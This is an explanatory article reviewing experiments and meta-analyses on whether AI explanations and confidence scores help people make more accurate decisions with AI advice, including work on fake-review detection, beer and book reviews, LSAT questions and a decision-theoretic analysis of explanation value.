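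The choice of tasks also explains part of the AI's lead. Researchers chose fake-review detection because people are bad at it. Guo and colleagues compared participants with an ideal decision-maker and found that always following the classifier would have beaten every condition in Lai and Tan's experiment. Even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from seeing people's answers as well as the classifier's, because people's answers contained so little information. Guo and colleagues concluded that the design was "poorly suited for studying complementary performance".

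Synergy is still possible when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Bansal and colleagues point out that a weaker partner can help if their mistakes are independent of the AI's, since they may notice errors that it misses. This is less likely when people and the AI get the same cases wrong. Bansal and colleagues add that the way a study presents advice or pays for answers can push people into simple habits, such as always trusting the AI.

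A team can finish just below its AI whether the explanations informed people or merely persuaded them. Teams in the meal study finished one point below the AI. People who saw photographs of similar meals caught most of the AI's errors, but they fell short of the AI because they also rejected some of its correct advice. Informative and merely persuasive explanations are easier to tell apart on a task where the AI is no more accurate than people, so Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments of that kind.

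### When is it worth bringing people closer to the AI?

Letting the AI decide is often not an option. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may not use a risk score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that they must know the score's limitations. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. If a person has to make the decision, their decisions with the explanation should be compared with their decisions without it, and 72.5% correct is much better than 61.9%, a gain of 106 correct decisions in every 1,000.

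People often reject correct advice, which leaves plenty of room for such gains. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets, including Lai and Tan's. On average, the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

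If the aim is only to raise acceptance, though, it is simpler to tell people how accurate the classifier is. In Lai and Tan's experiment, one sentence stating its accuracy raised acceptance at least as much as the heatmap did. Guo and colleagues found that people who saw that sentence were also better at choosing when to follow the AI. Unlike random highlights, which only look like reasons, the sentence is true and easy to check.

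Persuasion may also defeat the purpose of having a person make the decision. Bansal and colleagues worry about explanations that merely soothe experts such as doctors into agreeing with the computer, which they call "ethically fraught". If the law requires a human decision so that someone can catch the AI's mistakes, an explanation that makes people accept more of those mistakes undermines that requirement, even if average accuracy rises.

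How much that matters depends on how harmful the mistakes are, because the formula above counts every error equally. Suppose accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. Accepting more wrong and correct advice alike is then worthwhile only if k is less than a/(1 − a), which is 6.7 for an AI that is right 87% of the time and 3 for one that is right 75% of the time. The ratio k may be well below that limit when the mistake is wrongly deleting a hotel review, but above it when the mistake is missing a tumour.

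The accuracy in these formulas also has to be the AI's accuracy on the cases people face. The fake-review classifier learned from reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago. Lai and colleagues point out that a real guest reviewing a New York hotel may mention "Chicago" to make a specific comparison. If the classifier still counted the word as a sign of a fake, it would be right less often. If its accuracy fell below 50%, every increase in acceptance would make a moderator's decisions worse.

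## What happens when the AI is only about as accurate as the person?

An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong should be most useful when neither the person nor the AI is clearly better. Bansal and colleagues set up this situation in three tasks with 1,626 people recruited online. In two tasks, people decided whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam that tests logical reasoning.

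The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further for each task. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions right. The researchers then picked 50 clear-cut beer reviews and 50 clear-cut book reviews so that the AI got 42 of each 50 right, or 84%. It got 13 of the 20 LSAT questions right, or 65%.

### What participants saw

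One group worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The groups differed in what else they saw:

- The confidence-only group saw nothing more.
- A second group also saw reasons for the AI's top answer. For reviews, these were words that LIME had highlighted. For LSAT questions, they were a written argument of up to two sentences.
- A third group saw reasons for the AI's top two answers. In a review, for example, they saw the most positive words in one colour and the most negative in another.
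- A fourth group saw adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not.

The idea for adaptive explanations came from a pilot with 150 people and a simpler classifier. Giving reasons for the AI's top answer slightly improved participants' accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Both effects were weaker when participants saw reasons for both answers, so the researchers tried to combine the strengths of the two formats. They set the point for switching between them at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so half the reviews came with reasons for both answers.

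Highlights that made no intuitive sense also confused some pilot participants. The main study therefore added a group for each kind of review that saw adaptive explanations using phrases one of the researchers had chosen by hand. A researcher also produced all the LSAT arguments, because no software at the time could write reasonable ones. The researcher condensed the book's own explanations for correct answers and wrote supporting arguments in the same tone for wrong ones. A 2026 experiment on rationales from language models reused these arguments.

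Participants earned five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Someone who copied the AI would have gotten 84% right and missed both bonuses, so participants had a financial reason to look for its errors. They also learned the right answer after each review.

### Better teams, but not because of the explanations

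Every group with AI advice was more accurate on average than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, the AI got 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, a relative improvement of about 8.5% over working alone. The same advice brought relative improvements of 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT.

These teams achieved the complementary performance that the earlier studies had not, but explanations did not measurably help. People who saw an explanation of the top answer got 88% of beer reviews right, one percentage point less than the confidence-only group. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, and none is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

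| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer explained vs confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive explanations vs confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Top answer explained vs top two explained | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive explanations, hand-picked vs LIME | 0.19 | 0.43 | – |

The beer-review experiment was large enough to detect a useful benefit if there was one. With about 100 people per group and the spread of scores Bansal and colleagues report, the effect of explaining the top answer probably lies between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 0.6. The LSAT result is less precise because each person answered only 20 questions.

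Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, mark these results with an asterisk in their list of studies that found complementary performance, because people achieved it with confidence scores alone. Both had worked on the original experiments.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. The drop on the LSAT is unsurprising, because people who received wrong advice also received an argument that a researcher had written to support it.

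Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the top answer improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites the study for the finding that explanations raise acceptance of correct and incorrect advice alike, but that finding fits only two of the three tasks. The evidence for those two is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Bansal and colleagues report no significance tests for the results broken down by correct and wrong advice, and all participants in a task saw the same wrong recommendations, eight for beer reviews and seven for the LSAT.

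### Why persuasion stopped paying

When the AI is 84% accurate, the identity T = a·c + (1 − a)·r becomes T = 0.84c + 0.16r. Accepting correct advice one percentage point more often adds 0.84 points to the team's accuracy, and accepting wrong advice one point more often subtracts 0.16. An extra point of acceptance on correct advice is therefore cancelled only by 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25 extra points on wrong advice.

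This seems to favour explanations that persuade people to accept more advice, whether right or wrong. If an explanation made people accept ten percentage points more of all advice, their accuracy would rise by 6.8 points. The same change would add 7.4 points in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate. The AI's slightly lower accuracy therefore can't explain why the benefit disappeared. The bigger difference is that people working alone got 51% of the hotel reviews right but 82% of the beer reviews.

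People who are good at a task already accept most correct advice, so persuading them to accept more can raise accuracy only a little and could lower it by more. If the confidence-only group accepted 95% of the correct advice on beer reviews, it must have recovered from 57.5% of the AI's errors to reach 89% accuracy overall. An explanation could then raise c, the share of correct advice accepted, by at most 5 points, which would add 4.2 points to overall accuracy. But it could also lower r, the share of AI errors people recover from, by as much as 57.5 points, which would reduce overall accuracy by 9.2 points.

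Very small changes are enough for the two effects to cancel out. If people accept correct recommendations 2 percentage points more often and catch errors 10.5 points less often, accuracy stays at 89%. Over 50 reviews, each person accepts an average of 0.84 more correct recommendations and misses 0.84 more errors. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw only the AI's answer followed roughly two thirds of its advice, so there was much more room to persuade them to accept correct recommendations.

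On the LSAT, the break-even ratio is only 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, so each lost point of recovery costs more.

Rejecting more advice doesn't solve the problem either. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in a two-choice task, if an AI's accuracy is a, people who follow less than 2a − 1 of its advice can't be more accurate than the AI, even if they choose perfectly which advice to follow. For the review tasks, that threshold is 68%.

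Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data with their method of comparing people to an ideal decision-maker. They confirmed that explanations brought no significant gain, and found that the teams had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. People relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

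### Confidence scores already flagged most errors

On the reviews, the confidence score gave people much of that information. In each set of 50, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was above the switching point of about 89%, and on 18 of the 25 below it.

Someone who copied the AI on the 25 confident reviews and ignored it on the rest would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50 right, if they judged the doubtful beer reviews as accurately as people judged beer reviews in general (82%). That is 89%, the same as the confidence-only group. People may well find the doubtful reviews harder than average, but the calculation shows that a crude rule based on confidence could produce complementary performance without any explanation.

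Some participants described such a rule. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written answers about how people had used the AI, and 90 mentioned its confidence. Of those 90, 27% gave a cut-off below which they were likely to distrust the AI. The cut-off averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews.

Adaptive explanations were meant to encourage this behaviour, and to some extent they did. When the AI was unsure, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people who always saw an explanation of only its top answer. Their accuracy didn't measurably improve, though. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's confident errors are hard to notice, and that people who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves.

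Neither reason explains much on the review tasks. Each set contained only one confident error, which could change accuracy by two points at most, and because there were only two options, rejecting a wrong answer left only the right one. A more likely reason is that the AI was still right on 72% of the doubtful reviews. If people become equally wary of all its advice on those reviews, their accuracy there falls by 0.44 points for every point their acceptance rate drops. To gain from doubting the AI, they have to reject the seven wrong answers and still accept the eighteen correct ones.

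Participants still liked the adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of the confidence-only group. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, but accuracy was about the same in both groups, so the ratings would have been a poor guide to it.

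### How much the person and the AI can correct each other

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI can help each other. If both get 84% of reviews right but miss the same ones, no way of choosing between their answers can beat 84%. The best possible result depends on how often both are wrong, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, calculate as follows:

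both wrong = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the person and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to a two-choice task where each is wrong 16% of the time. The last column shows how often the person would have to choose correctly when the two disagree to reach 89% accuracy.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Best possible accuracy | Disagreements to settle correctly for 89% |
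|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 97.4% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 90.7% | 87% |
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 84% | Impossible |

When the person's and the AI's errors are more correlated, the two disagree less often, so the person has fewer chances to improve by choosing between their answers. This lowers the highest accuracy they can reach together and makes any given gain harder to achieve.

To see how much the AI could help on each task, Bansal and colleagues checked how many people got each item right on their own, and whether the AI got it right. On beer reviews and the LSAT, the AI was often right about items that many people missed, and it made some errors that most people would have avoided. Book reviews had few items that many people missed but the AI got right, so the AI could help less. This fits the small gain on that task and participants' written comments. Among those who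 judged book reviews, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.

Bansal and colleagues use the same data to explain why explanations did no harm on book reviews when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those errors themselves, and feedback after every review may have made them wary. One participant reported having "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". By contrast, a participant who had misjudged several beer reviews "switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI).

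This is plausible, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers attribute the small gain on book reviews to the AI's errors being much more strongly correlated with people's errors than on the other tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that most people were right where the AI was wrong. The explanation for the exception is therefore a guess, and the researchers present it as only one possibility.

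A large accuracy gap may also prevent a team from beating the AI, because people may correct the AI less when it is far more accurate than they are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found this "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies. They also show mathematically that complementary performance, where the team does better than either partner alone, depends on how well the person and the AI correct each other's errors. They found that a team can still achieve this when people are biased towards automated advice, provided that the person and the AI tend to make different errors. The beer-review teams seem to be an example, since they beat the AI even with explanations that made them miss more of its errors.

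Overlap can do further harm if people don't allow for it. When an AI has used the same evidence as the person, its agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and treating it as independent is called correlation neglect. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), when people make this mistake and overlap is high, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone, never for the AI to advise the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that a more capable AI can even make the team less accurate. These models describe idealised decision-makers, and the first rules out advice only when overlap is high. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the person and the AI read the same text but made different enough mistakes for the team to be more accurate than either alone.

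### How far the results apply

The experiments show that explanations added little or no benefit beyond a confidence score on these tasks. They don't show what explanations would have added to the AI's answer alone, because no group saw the answer without the confidence score. They also can't prove that the smaller accuracy gap removed the benefit found in some earlier studies, because Bansal and colleagues also used different tasks, a stronger baseline and a bonus for beating the AI. Testing this would require varying the gap on one task while keeping everything else the same.

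Participants also got feedback after every item, unlike in most real work, where a doctor or a loan officer may learn the outcome months later or never. This feedback gave them a way to learn when to trust the AI without using explanations. Whether feedback changes the effect of explanations has to be judged from the pooled evidence.

The review tasks were also easy. People took about 17 seconds per review, and someone who has just read that a beer was delicious learns little from seeing "delicious" highlighted. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions. They also measured only accuracy, so they may have missed a benefit in speed. Among people who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster.

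The LSAT experiment is the most dated. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight newer models, and one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, answered all 77 questions of the April 2025 exam correctly. On 1,037 questions from earlier exams, the five strongest models scored between 97% and 99%. Online workers are no longer close to the AI's accuracy on this task. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a person who rejects one in fifty of its correct answers has to catch 98% of its errors just to match its accuracy.

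## What do the experiments show when they are pooled?

Each experiment tests one task, one AI and one group of people, so its result may not hold elsewhere. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average. To put different tests on the same scale, researchers divide each difference between groups by the standard deviation of people's scores, which gives a standardised effect size, written SMD or Hedges' g. Suppose moderators judge 75% of hotel reviews correctly when they see the classifier's answer and 76% when they also see highlights, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highlights then have an effect size of 0.1 (1 divided by 10). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

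More precise experiments count for more. In the usual model, the weight of an experiment is

w = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty from sampling, which shrinks as more people take part, and τ² measures how much the true effect varies between experiments. If τ² is large, even a very large experiment can't dominate the average, because it measures the effect in only one setting.

A moderator is a feature of the experiments, such as the type of task, that is correlated with the size of the effect. It does not necessarily cause the difference in effects, because experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too.

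### How much explanations add to the AI's answer

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pools nine articles from a literature search up to February 2022. In each, different groups of people did a classification task under different conditions, and the researchers reported accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 27 articles. The table shows the average effects from both papers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

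| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice vs no advice | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice vs advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If the standard deviation is 10 points, Haag's averages amount to a gain of about 5 points over working alone, but only 0.9 points over seeing the AI's advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. The 10.6-point gain from heatmaps in Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment is far from typical.

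The two estimates in the second row are almost the same size, although only Haag's is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Haag pooled 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants, which is enough to detect a very small effect, while Schemmer and colleagues pooled 11 comparisons with about 1,000 participants. The two pools share some experiments, so neither result independently confirms the other.

The 11 comparisons came from six of the nine articles, because the other three had no prediction-only baseline. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations, and two of the 11 comparisons tested only those scores. Both effects were close to zero. Excluding them and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the average only to about 0.09.

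Individual effects ranged from −0.55 to 1.36. The lowest came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, where people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They got 60.0% right when the AI gave a rule to explain its answer and 63.9% when it gave only the answer. The same kind of explanation had an effect of 0.28 when people predicted incomes. The highest came from an experiment on choosing insulin doses in which only 15 people saw the explanation in question.

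Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. A company that adds explanations to its system could therefore see anything from a substantial loss to a substantial gain, even though the average effect is close to zero.

Their analysis also makes one earlier result look weaker. Buçinca and colleagues found a significant benefit in the meal experiment, using a test that treated every answer as independent. Schemmer and colleagues instead based their calculation on the number of people and got an effect of 0.50, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.02, which just includes zero.

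Compared with no advice, explained advice had an effect of 0.72 in tasks using text and 0.01 in tasks using tables of facts about a person. The AI's answers alone could account for this whole difference, so it is not evidence that explanations work better on text.

### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups, excluded participants after assigning them, or did not publish an analysis plan in advance. (A missing plan alone did not cost a study its low-risk rating.)

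The average benefit of adding an explanation to the AI's advice was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. These differences are larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Only four studies had a high risk of bias, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. The low-risk studies give the most credible estimate, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that range runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This makes a large average benefit very unlikely, though it doesn't prove that explanations have no effect.

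The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions differs significantly from zero, but this is not a good reason to prefer them, because the intervals for the other two types are much wider and both include 0.11. Haag searched only for these three types, so the analysis provides little evidence about written rationales.

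Both meta-analyses pooled only accuracy, so their averages also don't show how people treated correct and wrong advice. The average effect could be near zero even if explanations helped in some cases and did as much harm in others, as in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

### Trust rises more than accuracy

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of 0.20 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. This is a weak relationship, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust.

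The correlation of 0.20 is still larger than the effect on accuracy. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to a standardised effect of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two pools contain different studies and a correlation doesn't establish cause and effect. People who already trust a system may also find it easier to understand. But the figures are consistent with individual experiments in which people preferred an AI that gave explanations but didn't make better decisions with it.

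### When teams beat the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so they yielded 370 effects.

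On average, teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better (g = −0.23). Teams beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on every task:

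| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People reached 90% accuracy on the bird photographs, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they accepted every correct recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

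The simpler habit of sticking with one's own answer may also contribute. *Beyond AI advice* found that people who disagree with an AI usually keep their own answer, even when the AI is right. Someone more accurate than the AI therefore stays close to their own accuracy, and accepting a few good corrections is enough to beat it. When the AI is much more accurate, the same habit leaves them well below the AI's accuracy.

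Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) examined 44 articles on experts who used AI advice and reached a slightly different conclusion. They found that a person and an AI together outperform each of them alone only when both perform at similar, high levels. This is compatible with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues, because they grouped experiments by which partner performed better, not by the size of the gap.

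Synergy did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and experiments without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to relative skill, the type of task and the division of labour. Their comparison is a weak test of explanations because it is partly between different experiments with different tasks. Haag's comparison is a better test because each group that saw explanations had a control group in the same study.

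Equal effect sizes also need not mean equal gains in accuracy, because the tests differed in length. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on as few as 15 items. On a short test, luck spreads people's scores further apart. If everyone had the same true accuracy of 75%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 11 points with 15 items but only 2 points with 500. A gain of 2 points would then have an effect size of 0.18 on the short test and about 1 on the long one. The difference is smaller in practice because people also vary in skill.

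### Do gains need a superior AI?

In the pooled results, people did better with the AI than without it. The improvement was 0.74 where the AI was better than people, significantly more than where people were better. This is unsurprising, since a better adviser has more to offer. The pattern reverses when the team is compared with the better of the two partners working alone, with teams faring better on this measure where people were better than the AI.

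Neither result concerns what the explanation added to the AI's answer, and no meta-analysis described here has tested whether that benefit depends on the AI being better than the person at the task. Haag could not include the AI's accuracy as a moderator, partly because too few studies reported the necessary figures. Vaccaro and colleagues tested explanations and relative skill separately, but did not report whether explanations helped more when the AI was better than the person. Their published data include both variables, so other researchers could examine this.

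The small pool assembled by Schemmer and colleagues shows that having an AI that outperforms people does not guarantee that explanations will help. The AI was clearly better than people in both the meal experiment and the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, yet the estimated effect of explanations was 0.50 on meals and −0.49 on incomes. The income estimate comes from nine people per group, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the two results show no sign of a consistent benefit.

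The claim also includes the condition that the AI will beat the team, which nobody can know before an experiment. A designer deciding whether to add explanations can measure the accuracy of the AI and the users separately. But whether the team does worse than the AI depends partly on the explanations, so the designer can't use that as a condition for adding them.

### Explanations with and without feedback

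Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked which of the 74 papers collected by Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the right answer after a case. Only 10 did so in any condition. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session with no practice and no feedback.

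The table shows the average synergy, again measured against the better partner. The bottom row comes from the supplement to an earlier version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025).

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (148 effects) | 0.30 (24 effects) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (124 effects) | −0.02 (74 effects) |

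When teams were given explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. When they were given both, they tended to do better than either alone. The Bayes factor was 21, meaning the data are 21 times as likely if feedback makes a difference in these experiments as if it doesn't. Without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

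This is plausible because a moderator who learns which reviews were fake can discover that the classifier tends to be wrong when it highlights "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel. Without feedback, the moderator may take the same highlight as a reason to agree.

The evidence for it is thin. The average of 0.30 has a credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so it could be zero or slightly negative. It rests on 24 effects from at most five papers, because the supplement lists only five in which people received both feedback and explanations. It is unclear how many effects each paper supplied, because the counts in that list add up to 137 effects instead of the 98 with feedback that Berger and colleagues report.

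In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues, one of the five papers, 11 groups across three tasks received explanations and feedback. If the pool counts each group once, these groups make up almost half of the 24 effects. They were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but not measurably more accurate than the groups that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Their synergy therefore isn't evidence that explanations work when people get feedback.

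The paper on reoffending and income, also one of the five, had a prediction-only baseline. Its participants received feedback too, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. So in two of the five papers, everyone received feedback, and researchers found no clear benefit from adding explanations.

Berger and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show what explanations add for people who get feedback, because it compares explained advice with and without feedback. Answering that question would require comparing the two figures in the right-hand column of the table, 0.30 and −0.02. Their intervals overlap widely, and Berger and colleagues did not report a test of the difference.

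The apparent effect of feedback may also reflect other differences between the experiments. For example, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and relative skill was one of the strongest moderators in the original meta-analysis. Berger and colleagues added each of the original moderators to their model, and the effects kept the same direction every time. But with so few papers, statistical adjustment can't reliably separate the effect of feedback from the effects of those experiments' other unusual features.

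None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment. That would be a much better test, and later researchers have tried it. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, and they made two claims more cautious in the published version. They changed "crucial" to "promising" in the title's description of learning, and they now state that explanations increase synergy "mainly", rather than "only", when people get feedback.

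In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to follow an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals about its performance. This learning can raise accuracy even if people never find out which recommendations are wrong.

Real work may offer fewer chances to learn than these experiments did. In nearly all the conditions with feedback, participants learned the right answer after every case, which doesn't happen in most real work. All 370 effects come from artificial settings in which people had a single task, and 332 come from experiments with one session. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, argues that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions.

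## Can an explanation tell people anything they could not already see?

When software highlights "Chicago" in a hotel review, the moderator could already read that word. The software computes its highlights from the review and the classifier's answer, which are both on the screen. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to prove that in one precise sense such highlights can't give the moderator new information. Their argument helps explain the small average benefit in the pooled experiments.

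### What information is worth

Guo and colleagues describe a task as a decision problem with a set of possible states of the world (a review is fake or genuine), a set of actions (delete it or keep it), a score for each combination of action and state, and a probability for each state. A signal is anything the decision-maker sees before acting, such as the text of the review.

They then imagine an ideal decision-maker. This person knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates the probabilities correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Nobody who sees the same signals can do better on average. If R(V) is the ideal decision-maker's average score after seeing a signal V, and R(∅) is their average score when they know only how common each state is, then

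value of information = R(V) − R(∅)

Information has value only if it can change the decision. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. The doctor loses 100 points for a biopsy on a healthy patient, none for a biopsy on a sick patient, and 10 for skipping the biopsy, whether or not the patient is sick. The doctor should therefore order the biopsy only if the disease is at least 90% likely. A test result that raises the probability from 50% to 80% has no value here, because the doctor would decide against the biopsy either way.

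### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from highlights

Call the input X, the AI's prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute Z from X and Ŷ. Proposition 1 states that the explanation then adds nothing to the ideal decision-maker's score:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Anyone who has the input and the prediction, and knows the method, can work out the explanation, so seeing it can't change the probability that the review is fake. The best action and the expected score therefore stay the same too. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result, that processing a signal can never make it more valuable, whatever the decision. This also holds for LIME, which samples at random, because random noise is unrelated to whether a review is fake.

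Suppose half of 100 reviews are fake, and a classifier labels a review "fake" whenever the text mentions Chicago.

| Review | Fake | Genuine | Classifier's answer | Ideal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Chicago, hotel is in Chicago | 34 | 6 | Fake | Fake |
| Names Chicago, hotel is in New York | 2 | 8 | Fake | Genuine |
| Does not name Chicago | 14 | 36 | Genuine | Genuine |

Someone who sees nothing gets 50 reviews right. Someone who copies the classifier gets 34 + 2 + 36 = 72. The ideal decision-maker, who overrules the classifier on New York hotels, gets 34 + 8 + 36 = 78, so the text adds 28 correct answers. If the software then highlights "Chicago", the ideal decision-maker still gets 78, because they had already taken the word into account.

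A hurried moderator who had been copying the classifier may look at the highlighted word, notice that the hotel is in New York and reject the advice, which raises that moderator's score from 72 to 78. Another moderator who had been checking the city may take the highlight as a sign that the classifier is reliable and start copying it, and so drop from 78 to 72. The same highlight can raise a score by six points, lower it by six or leave it unchanged, depending on what the person was doing before.

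It is easy to read too much into Proposition 1. Guo and colleagues point out that an ideal decision-maker who knows the input gains nothing from the AI's prediction either. Yet AI predictions clearly help people. The result also assumes that the ideal decision-maker already knows everything the classifier could have learned from its training data. Most moderators don't know that fake reviews tend to name the city, so a highlight could in principle teach them that.

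The result also depends on the person seeing everything the AI sees. If a classifier used an account's posting history and the moderator saw only the text, an explanation that mentioned nine reviews in one hour would be real news. (The website could also just show the moderator the posting history.)

### How an explanation can help an imperfect person

So an explanation of this kind can help only people who don't make full use of the input and the prediction. That includes nearly everyone, and Guo and colleagues describe three ways people fall short.

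A misinformed person gets only an imprecise sense of the information in the input. For example, a moderator may be unable to turn a 200-word review into a sensible probability that it is fake. Highlights help if they are easier to interpret than the full text. A misoptimising person knows the odds but doesn't reliably act on them, perhaps for lack of time. Highlights may help this person judge whether the prediction is right, by comparing the words that drove it with their own idea of what a fake review looks like.

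Someone who knows nothing about what distinguishes fake reviews from real ones, or about how good the classifier is, can't judge whether "Chicago" is a good reason for a prediction. Highlighting the word therefore gives them no grounds for changing their mind. They need information that bears directly on the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* calls it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI. In the beer-review experiment, the confidence score provided much of the benefit that people had hoped to get from explanations.

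### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues propose three measurements, which they pair with three plain questions in the version they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026.

**Theoretical value** measures how much useful information the task contains that an explanation could help reveal. It is the ideal decision-maker's score with the input minus their score without it, R(X) − R(∅), which is 28 points in the invented example.

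**Human-complementary value** measures whether that information goes beyond what people already use. Researchers collect people's own judgements, H, and then calculate R(H, X) − R(H), the amount the input adds for an ideal decision-maker who already knows those judgements.

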